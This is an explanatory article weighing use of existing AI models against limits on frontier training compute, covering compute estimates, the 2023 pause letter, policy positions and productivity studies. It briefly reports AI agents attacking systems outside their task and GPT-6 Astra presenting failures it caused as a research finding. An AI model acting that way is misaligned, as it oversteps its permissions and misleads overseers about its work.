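# Using existing AI systems versus restricting compute for frontier model training

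## The choice between using AI models and training larger ones

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) need computing power, or compute, to train new models and to run the ones they have already trained. Some researchers and policymakers argue that existing models could provide most of AI's near-term benefits, and that companies should therefore slow or stop training larger ones. Others reply that the benefits depend on better models, that limits on training would not survive competition, or that wide use is itself dangerous. The dispute mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached at a given date.

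### How developers make and run a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, numbers that the training software adjusts. In pretraining, the first large run, the software compares the model's predictions on a very large body of text with the tokens that actually follow, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a recent example from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. Only 49 billion of the parameters are active for any one token, because its "mixture of experts" design routes each token through a small part of the network.

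A pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, which is all training after the first large run, deals with this. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding. Each specialist learned from high-quality examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards answers that meet set criteria. The company then trained a single model to reproduce the specialists' behaviour, a step called distillation.

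Inference means running a trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters. The system first processes the whole request, then generates the answer one token at a time. Developers run inference externally to serve customers and internally for their own research.

Much current use involves agent workflows, in which a model plans, uses software tools and carries out many steps with little human input. A model alone can answer a question or summarise a document. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), on the blog Second Thoughts, explains that for larger projects, a surrounding program such as Codex or Claude Code breaks the work into tasks the model can handle. This kind of use takes a lot of compute. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, assumes that an ordinary request has 8,000 tokens of input for 1,000 tokens of output, and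 that a long agent request has 128,000 tokens of input for the same output.

### How much computation training takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computers perform on decimal numbers. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual estimate by counting these operations. To process one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Training also requires a backward pass through the network, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much as the forward one. The total is about 6N operations per token. For D tokens of training text,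 the compute C is therefore:

C ≈ 6ND

For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, N is 49 billion, since only the active parameters are used to process a given token, and D is 33 trillion. The product, 6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³), is about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a figure more than 30 times too high.

A FLOP is a single operation, and the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations it performs each second. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, rates a cluster of 9,600 of the company's new training chips at 1.21 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that speed, the DeepSeek calculation would take about 22 hours. A real run takes longer because clusters rarely reach their rated speed.

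The estimate is also rough because it excludes post-training and most of the compute used for attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues left out most of the attention compute because it was small for the short texts they used, but it grows with the length of the text. The formula is still good enough to compare runs that differ by large factors. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run publicly known by mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 50 times the DeepSeek figure. It also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

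Developers have been willing to pay for this growth partly because they can predict its effect on the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates the loss to the size of a run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives its general form as L∞ + aC^(−α), where C is the compute used, L∞ is a floor below which the loss does not fall, a is a constant, and α determines how fast the loss approaches the floor as compute increases.

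The exponent is usually small. Kaplan and colleagues found a value of about 0.05 for compute when model size and data grow in the best proportion. Under their fit, which assumes no minimum loss, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These are patterns in data, and they can change with the training method or outside the measured range. The loss alone also does not indicate how much better a model will be at writing software or reading a medical scan.

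A larger training run can use more text rather than a larger model. But a model with too few parameters cannot absorb the text, and extra parameters remain poorly trained if there is too little text. The formula above leads to the developer's problem as stated in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024): choose N and D to minimise the predicted loss, subject to 6ND equalling the available compute. A cap on the training compute a developer may use therefore limits the product of N and D, but the developer can still trade one against the other.

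### Why training and use compete for chips

Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, a third of what training takes. Pretraining on D tokens therefore takes roughly as many operations as processing 3D tokens for users. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 3D is 99 trillion tokens. Customers of OpenAI's API, a service that mostly businesses use, were consuming 15 billion tokens a minute in late March 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. If V4-Pro handled that traffic, its inference would use as much compute as its pretraining in less than five days. This comparison counts only arithmetic. When a model generates an answer, the chips spend much of their time moving data from memory, so inference can occupy them for longer than the number of operations suggests.

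Developers use largely the same chips to conduct research, train models and run products, as Epoch AI explains in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). Google has begun to specialise its chips, giving the TPU 8t more computing throughput for training and the TPU 8i more memory bandwidth for inference. Specialisation makes each chip more efficient at its intended job, but Vahdat writes that both can run various workloads.

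Companies therefore have to divide their compute between running models and training new ones. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, which serves around one billion users, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, based on press reports of the company's finances.

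The division of computing power causes conflict. OpenAI closed its video application Sora partly to free computing power for coding and business products, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "very tough trades" over projects the company could not pursue. The price of renting Nvidia's H100 chips on one-year contracts rose 60 per cent in a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for inference grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens providers process has been growing about tenfold. The shortage may not be uniform, however. Brokers have described start-ups that rent more servers than they need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

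A halt to large training runs would free some of this capacity for customers, though less than the even split at OpenAI might suggest. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that besides the final run that produces a released model, companies use R&D compute for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for models they never release. The overlap between the two uses also makes a halt harder to enforce, since a company can buy chips to serve customers and later train a model on them.

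### The 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) brought the proposal to use existing models and hold back on larger ones to a wide public. The institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the letter on 22 March, and it now has 31,810 signatures. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly.

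During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Researchers would shift their focus to making existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust. The signatories also cited OpenAI's earlier statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and said that point had arrived.

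The letter ended with a promise that humanity could now enjoy a long "AI summer", in which people would reap the rewards of the systems they had and society would have time to adapt. The signatories did not estimate those rewards or compare them with what larger models might bring.

A week later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explicitly separated training from use. The pause would not cover systems already on the market or AI research in general, and would affect only the few developers able to train beyond GPT-4. Since "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to measure before training, the institute suggested using total training computation as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold.

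The institute replied to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. But it also accepted that the governance measures it wanted would take longer than six months, which seems to require a longer pause. A pause long enough to build new institutions would give competitors more time, so the institute's argument about six months does not apply to it.

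Training runs kept growing, and the frontier is now far past the limit the letter proposed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that one million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4. "Existing systems" therefore now refers to much more capable systems than it did in 2023. The institute also now asks for a different kind of limit. Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, with 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

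### The argument in five premises

The letter joined a claim about benefits to a claim about danger and left out several steps in between. In full, the argument runs:

1. Existing AI systems can yield large gains.
2. Most of these gains need no larger training runs.
3. Further scaling adds serious risks that using existing systems does not.
4. Governments or companies can limit training while use continues.
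5. The limits can survive competition between companies and between countries.

The conclusion is that society should make fuller use of the systems it has and limit the training of larger ones.

The first premise depends on the adoption gap, the difference between what available systems can do and what organisations use them for. If the gap is wide, existing systems can provide years of further benefit even with no new models. But a wide gap is no reason to stop training, since a society could close it and train larger models at the same time. The argument therefore needs a second premise, that limiting training would lose little of the benefit.

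How much is lost by restricting training depends on which benefits are counted and over what period. Most of the gains over the next three years may be a small part of the gains over thirty, and missing a treatment that only a stronger model could find would be a large loss to the people who needed it. A restriction might also limit the use of existing models. Improving them through more post-training uses training compute, so a strict cap on total training compute might forbid it even without a new pretraining run.

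The third premise depends on whether larger models add dangers that differ in kind or degree from those of existing systems. Existing systems may still be harmful, and the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation, weaponisation and harm to workers among the effects of AI systems of any capacity. But if most of the danger comes from wide use, a policy that encourages use while limiting training restricts the wrong activity.

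Even if the first three premises hold, a limit could fail in practice. The fourth premise concerns whether regulators can tell one use of a chip from another, and the fifth concerns what happens when some developers comply and others do not. If the limits bind only careful developers, less careful ones may take the lead. This would be a stronger objection to one country or company acting alone than to a treaty, whose parties could make their limits conditional on each other's.

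The conclusion depends more on some of the five premises than on others. Someone who considers the risks in the third premise grave enough could give up the second, accept that society would lose large benefits, and still favour a limit. But without the fourth and fifth premises, there may be no workable policy, however large the risk.

### Four positions on training and use

Google's position, at least in practice, is to scale and deploy. Vahdat announces a training chip that should shorten frontier model development from months to weeks and an inference chip that should let businesses serve nearly twice as many customers at the same cost, but he offers no argument about public policy. As a policy, scaling and deploying makes sense for those who reject the second or third premise, because they believe that better models bring benefits existing ones cannot, or that developers can handle the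 risks along the way.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours deployment with pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without necessarily stopping it. Under the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm the work. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he thinks much would be lost if progress ended. He also fears that if careful developers did not build the technology, authoritarian powers would end up controlling it.

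Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. The models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his view in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. His objection to the earlier pause is strong for technical research but weaker against the letter's other purpose, since legislators can set up a regulator or write liability rules without an advanced model to experiment on.

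A third group would let deployment continue but halt training above a certain size. The 2023 letter called for this, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) developed it into a detailed plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. One of them, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. Their "Compute Pause Button" would temporarily stop training runs that exceed a set amount of compute, through restrictions built into chips, tracking of chips from factory to user, and legal controls on production and export. They prefer limiting compute to setting limits based on tests of dangerous capabilities, because such tests cannot reveal unknown ways a model might fail.

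Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ FLOP, which regulatory proposals often use as an initial ceiling. The pretraining of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall just under it, although DeepSeek describes the model as only about three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the compute needed for a given capability, would make any fixed number outdated, and they want expert panels to revise it. Their plan could also limit use, since some of the hardware controls they consider would restrict the deployment of models.

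In April 2026, legislators in Maine voted to ban the construction of data centres above 20 megawatts until November 2027, as the Hindustan Times reported in *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other American states were considering similar ones. The same data centre can train models and run them, so a construction ban slows the growth of both activities, though existing centres may continue to do either. Much of the opposition to data centres comes from concern about electricity bills, and people can support a ban for that reason without having a view on the risks of frontier models.

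## What current AI systems have been shown to add to productivity

The first premise of the argument is that existing AI systems can yield large gains. Researchers have tested it mainly by measuring productivity, or output per hour worked. To measure AI's effect, they have to estimate what the same workers would have produced without it. Early adopters are often more productive to begin with, so simply comparing users with non-users would overstate what AI adds. The better studies randomly assign who may use AI or on which tasks, or they compare people who received it at different times.

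Each result also applies to a particular generation of tools. The chatbots of 2023 answered questions, while the agents of 2026 edit files, run programs and check the output. Studies of the older tools are still useful for their methods, but their numbers are out of date.

### Customer support

In the best-known early study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed customer support staff whose employer gave them an AI assistant. The assistant, which used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, suggested replies that staff could use or ignore. The sample was 5,179 people, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare staff who already had it with colleagues who did not.

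*An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that staff using an AI assistant resolved about 14 per cent more issues per hour. Newer and less skilled workers gained most, and the most skilled gained little. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues think the assistant spread the habits of the best staff to everyone else. If they are right, the gain is limited, because the assistant brings weaker workers closer to the level of the best but does little to improve the best.

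A newer field experiment, at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, had a less favourable result. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that AI help improved exchanges between staff and customers but not how well staff resolved customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of the top performers. The staff in the earlier study handled long technical questions from businesses, where a good suggestion can lead directly to a solution. A politer answer may not resolve a shopper's problem, such as waiting for a refund.

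### Trials with software developers

Many of the studies concern software developers, whose work leaves detailed digital records. In an early study by GitHub, which makes the coding assistant Copilot, 95 developers built a simple web server, and those with Copilot finished 55 per cent faster. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that this figure was widely repeated even though it came from a single two-hour exercise. A later randomised trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that the average gain in this trial was 26 per cent, most of it among junior developers. Both studies tested tools from before 2025.

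*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested AI in a harder setting. In this study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, 16 developers brought 246 tasks from mature projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers decided at random, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

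The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they actually took 19 per cent longer when they could use it. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The models are also long out of date. But the developers' error about their own speed is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports, including those of companies. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites an August 2026 study by the consultancy McKinsey in which a quarter of organisations reported that productivity at least doubled and 30 per cent reported that it fell.

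Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more (METR, 2026). The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect on completion time.

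METR considers these figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

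A study can underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose AI halves the time for 30 tasks out of 100 and doesn't affect the other 70. If all the tasks are equally long, the true saving is 15 per cent, but if a developer withholds those 30 tasks, the researchers will measure no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. It believes AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence about how much.

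Measurements of task time had also become unreliable, because some developers ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent finished, and could not say how long a task had taken. METR is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments and returning to fixed tasks that the researchers choose.

### Microsoft's rollout of coding agents

The most informative field study of the newer tools comes from Microsoft. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed engineers who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Developers direct these agents by typing instructions in a terminal. The study counted merged pull requests, which are sets of changes that the team has accepted into a program.

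Without random assignment, the researchers built an artificial comparison group. The adopters were active engineers who used one of the tools in the week of 5 January, and the non-users were a sample of colleagues who never used either. The researchers divided the non-users into ten groups and trained a statistical model to predict the adopters' daily output from the output of those groups. They used 461 days of data from before the rollout, then ran the model forward for 115 days to estimate what the adopters would have produced without the agents.

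The adopters merged 24 per cent more pull requests than the model predicted, with an interval from 14.5 to 33.7 per cent. As a check, the researchers ran the model as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and correctly found no effect. The gain was 29 per cent in February and 20 per cent in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. An earlier study of Cursor by He and colleagues found a gain that had disappeared by the third month.

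Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15 per cent more in weeks with three days of agent use than in their own weeks without any, and 50 per cent more in weeks with five or more days. The larger figure may overstate the agent's effect, because an engineer with many routine changes to make will probably use the agent more often and would have merged more that week anyway. The researchers therefore treat this result as an association.

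Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot inside their code editors for years, so the 24 per cent comes on top of what older AI tools provided, and the total effect of AI on their work could be larger. The effect on useful output could be smaller, because engineers can split the same work into more pull requests, and the count doesn't measure whether the code causes problems later. The researchers work for Microsoft and disclose that it sells AI tools and owns the maker of one of the two products.

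Other counts of code have risen much faster. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of the work, so Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates the effect on total output. He calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. Epoch AI studied OpenAI's public repository for its Codex agent and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to estimates from three AI models.

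Engineers still have to review the code that AI agents write. Microsoft used GitHub's cloud-based coding agent on the core of .NET, a widely used programming platform with millions of lines of code. Over ten months, the agent opened 878 pull requests and the team merged 535, according to a summary on daily.dev. The agent did best at clean-up work and worst at improving performance, and clear written instructions raised its success rate from about 42 to 71 per cent. By the end, the team spent less effort getting code written but was short of time to review it. If writing code takes half of an engineer's week and becomes twice as fast, the week's work still takes three-quarters as long.

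### Earnings and hours in Denmark

If AI saves workers a lot of time, it might eventually change their pay or hours. Denmark is a good place to check this because its government keeps monthly records of both. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links those records, up to December 2024, to surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations with high exposure to AI. It compares changes in earnings and hours for workers and workplaces that took up chatbots with changes for those that did not.

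Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on average earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after the release of ChatGPT. The same was true of intensive users and early adopters. Employers did create new tasks, such as checking AI output, and some users moved into better-paid occupations, but the researchers found too few of them to shift average earnings.

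Part of the explanation is in an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), which put the average time saving at 3 per cent, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week. Little of it passed through to wages. An employer may keep the gain, or the worker may spend the hour on something else, and the records would not show a change in either case. The result is therefore evidence against a large early effect on the labour market, but weaker evidence about productivity. The data also end before companies began to use agents widely.

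### Whole projects done by agents

An agent that finishes a job unaided could save far more than a few per cent of someone's week. The Remote Labor Index, a test by the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, measures how often agents can do this with freelance work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects that 358 freelancers on Upwork had completed, including architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and about $633. The automation rate is the share of projects for which experts decide that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

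When the test appeared, the best agent passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates for newer models of 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5. That rise took less than eight months. The published ranking does not include the versions of Fable that Anthropic has released since.

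Some of the improvement came from how the testers ran the models. The original agents could spend up to $30 per project. The newer ones could spend up to $50, or $150 in Fable 5's case, and worked with a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this loop improves results in practice.

The budgets also allow a rough estimate of whether such agents would save clients money. Suppose a client gives every project to Fable 5 and hires a freelancer only when the agent fails. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent and an average fee of $633, the client avoids about $100 in fees per project. The agent can cost up to $150 per project, and at that price the client loses money even before paying anyone to judge the results. However, many runs cost less than the limit, and the estimate assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive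 projects as on cheap ones. The result would be very different for a client who could tell beforehand which projects suit the agent.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the output by the standards Epoch applies to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, and every piece of work would have needed revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the next versions did not meet the employee standard either.

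These results partly reflect how the tasks were selected. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A test that drops tasks once AI can do them will always show AI failing. Scores for complete success also leave out the value of a useful draft, which saves time whenever correcting it is quicker than starting from nothing.

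AI systems struggle even more with longer projects. The testing company Artificial Analysis built 91 tasks from the messages, transcripts and data files of projects lasting several weeks. Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3 per cent of them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Stronger models tended to meet the obvious requirements but miss details that could be found only by combining several sources.

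Even high scores on these benchmarks would not show that AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that tasks of this kind are well defined and largely self-contained, while much of an actual job is not. The freelance test, for instance, excludes any project that requires talking to the client.

### A software rewrite

One of the most impressive results from a single project is the translation of Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Sumner and his team work at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and for much of the work he used a version of Fable 5 that the company had not yet released.

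At the prices customers pay, the computation would have cost about $165,000 (Willison, 2026), or about 31 cents per line of the original. The agents generated 690 million tokens and read many times more, mostly text that the system had already processed and could reuse. Nobody could check a change of more than a million lines by reading it, so the team relied on about a million automatic checks that did not depend on the programming language, and on code review meant to find faults. When something went wrong, they corrected the process that produced the code instead of repairing the code by hand. The new version has run inside Claude Code since June 2026, and hardly any users noticed the change.

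A published success proves that something can be done and shows what it cost in one case. This case is stronger evidence than a demonstration because one of Anthropic's main products now depends on the result. But Sumner both carried out the project and chose to write about it, and a team whose rewrite failed has less reason to publish. A single success therefore provides no basis for estimating how often such rewrites succeed.

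The size of the saving is also uncertain. It depends on how long the job would have taken without AI, which nobody observed, and the developers in Becker and colleagues' study misjudged this even for tasks they had just finished. The $165,000 leaves out the engineers' pay. If a company would never have paid a team to do the rewrite by hand, its gain is the value of the new version of its program, which may be much less than a manual rewrite would have cost.

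Rewriting an existing program is also unusually well suited to agents, because the old program fully specifies what the new one must do and automatic tests can detect most differences in behavior. A company that wants a new product has no old program to work from or test against.

### From tasks to the whole economy

A saving on one kind of work matters to the economy in proportion to the size of that work. Economists have a formula for this, a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

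gain in total productivity ≈ share of output affected × average cost saving

If AI cuts costs by 20 per cent in activities that make up a tenth of the economy, total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital that go into it) rises by about 2 per cent.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the formula to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy was exposed to AI. Research on computer vision suggested that companies could profitably automate 23 per cent of such work within ten years. He multiplied the two figures to get an affected share of 4.6 per cent.

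For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two early studies. One had found that ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by 40 per cent, and the other was the 14 per cent gain in customer support. The average is 27 per cent of labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs in the work concerned, so total costs fall by about 14.4 per cent. The result is:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66 per cent over ten years, or less than 0.1 per cent a year. He thought even this might be too high, because the early studies it relied on covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

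Anthropic applied the same theorem in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), using Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken with and without its help. The average estimated time saving was about 80 per cent. Anthropic calculated that labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 per cent a year if the whole economy adopted such models over ten years. In Acemoglu's measure, that is about 1.1 per cent a year, or 11 per cent over the decade, some 17 times his result.

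Anthropic's estimate is higher than Acemoglu's because it implies both a larger cost saving and a larger share of output affected by AI. With labour at 60 per cent of costs, saving 80 per cent of labour time lowers total costs by 48 per cent, over three times Acemoglu's figure. A gain of 11 per cent then requires AI to affect about 23 per cent of output, five times his share. This reconstruction is rough, since Anthropic added up many tasks with different savings. But 23 per cent is close to the 20 per cent that Acemoglu started with before he excluded work that companies would not find profitable to automate, which left 4.6 per cent. Anthropic did not exclude such work.

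Anthropic's figure for the time saved is the weaker of its two inputs, because a model estimated it from transcripts, which do not include the time people spend checking and correcting the work afterwards. Trials count at least some of that time.

For 2026, the Microsoft study can supply a measured saving. An engineer who produces 24 per cent more in the same time needs about 19 per cent less time for each item, since 1 − 1/1.24 ≈ 0.19. In weeks of heavy use, when output was 50 per cent higher, the figure is 33 per cent. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following results:

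| Inputs | Share of output affected | Labour time saved | Labour's share of costs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 4.6% | 27% | 0.53 | 0.66% |
| Acemoglu's share, Microsoft's average saving | 4.6% | 19% | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| All exposed work, Microsoft's average saving | 20% | 19% | 0.53 | 2% |
| All exposed work, Microsoft's heavy-use saving | 20% | 33% | 0.53 | 3.5% |
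| Anthropic, 2025 (reconstructed) | 23% | 80% | 0.60 | 11% |

The measured saving for 2026 is lower than the one Acemoglu used, so updating only that input lowers his estimate. Most of the increase comes from extending AI to all the work it could help with, which depends on what companies find worth paying for. The Danish data give a similar range. If every worker in an economy saved 3 per cent of their time, as the Danish workers did with early chatbots, productivity would rise by about 1.6 per cent.

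A gain of 2 to 3.5 per cent would be worth roughly $600 billion to $1 trillion a year in the United States, whose economy produces about $30 trillion. That is large compared with the gains from most technologies, which supports the first premise, but it is far smaller than the transformation some developers expect from AI. The estimate assumes that other exposed work would benefit as much as programming, which may be optimistic because Hong and colleagues found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. The estimate could also be too low, because the 20 per cent exposed share comes from judgements people made in 2023 about much weaker models, and the gains would double if that share is now twice as large.

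The formula also has limits that better inputs would not remove. It works best for small changes and assumes a fixed set of tasks. A new drug would count only as a cheaper way of doing something people already do, and the mathematical proofs that teams of agents have found would hardly count at all. The formula also omits benefits that people do not pay for. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, meaning its value to users beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year, or a little over half a per cent of the country's output.

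## How much existing capability remains unused

Companies would have to use AI for all the work it could help with to gain 2 to 3.5 per cent, and most are far from doing so. Some people infer from this gap that little would be lost by limiting training, which follows only if organisations could close the gap with the models they already have.

### Why the adoption figures disagree

Estimates of AI use in American workplaces run from 16 per cent to more than half, mainly because they count different things. The Census Bureau surveys businesses, and it found that 17 to 20 per cent used AI between December 2025 and May 2026, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Its newest figure is 25 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). These figures give every business equal weight, although large firms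 use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

The wording of the question also matters. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A builder who used a chatbot only to write advertisements might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated employment-weighted AI use at 11 per cent from the last answers to the old question. The new question gave 32 per cent within weeks, too soon for adoption to have tripled.

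Payment records give a higher figure. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026). The data appear to come from the payments company Ramp, whose customers are not a random sample of firms.

Other surveys collect answers from workers, some of whom use AI on their own initiative. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates daily users from people who use AI a few times a year. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked specifically about generative AI in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* uses the same survey to estimate how many hours people work with AI and how many hours it saves them.

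| What the survey counts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI in any function, late 2026 | 25% | IBTimes UK |
| The same, weighted by employment, early 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Employees using AI at least a few times a year, August 2026 | 53% | Gallup |
| Workers using generative AI for their job, May 2026 | 45% | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week, spring 2026 | 39% | FRED Blog |
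| Employees using AI daily, August 2026 | 16% | Gallup |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, spring 2026 | 6.3% | FRED Blog |
| Working hours saved, spring 2026 | 2.2% | FRED Blog |

The share of work hours in which people use AI comes closest to measuring the gap between what AI could help with and what it is used for. Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with 20 per cent of work. If that is right, workers use it for roughly a third of the work it could assist. The true fraction is probably smaller, because the estimate predates today's models.

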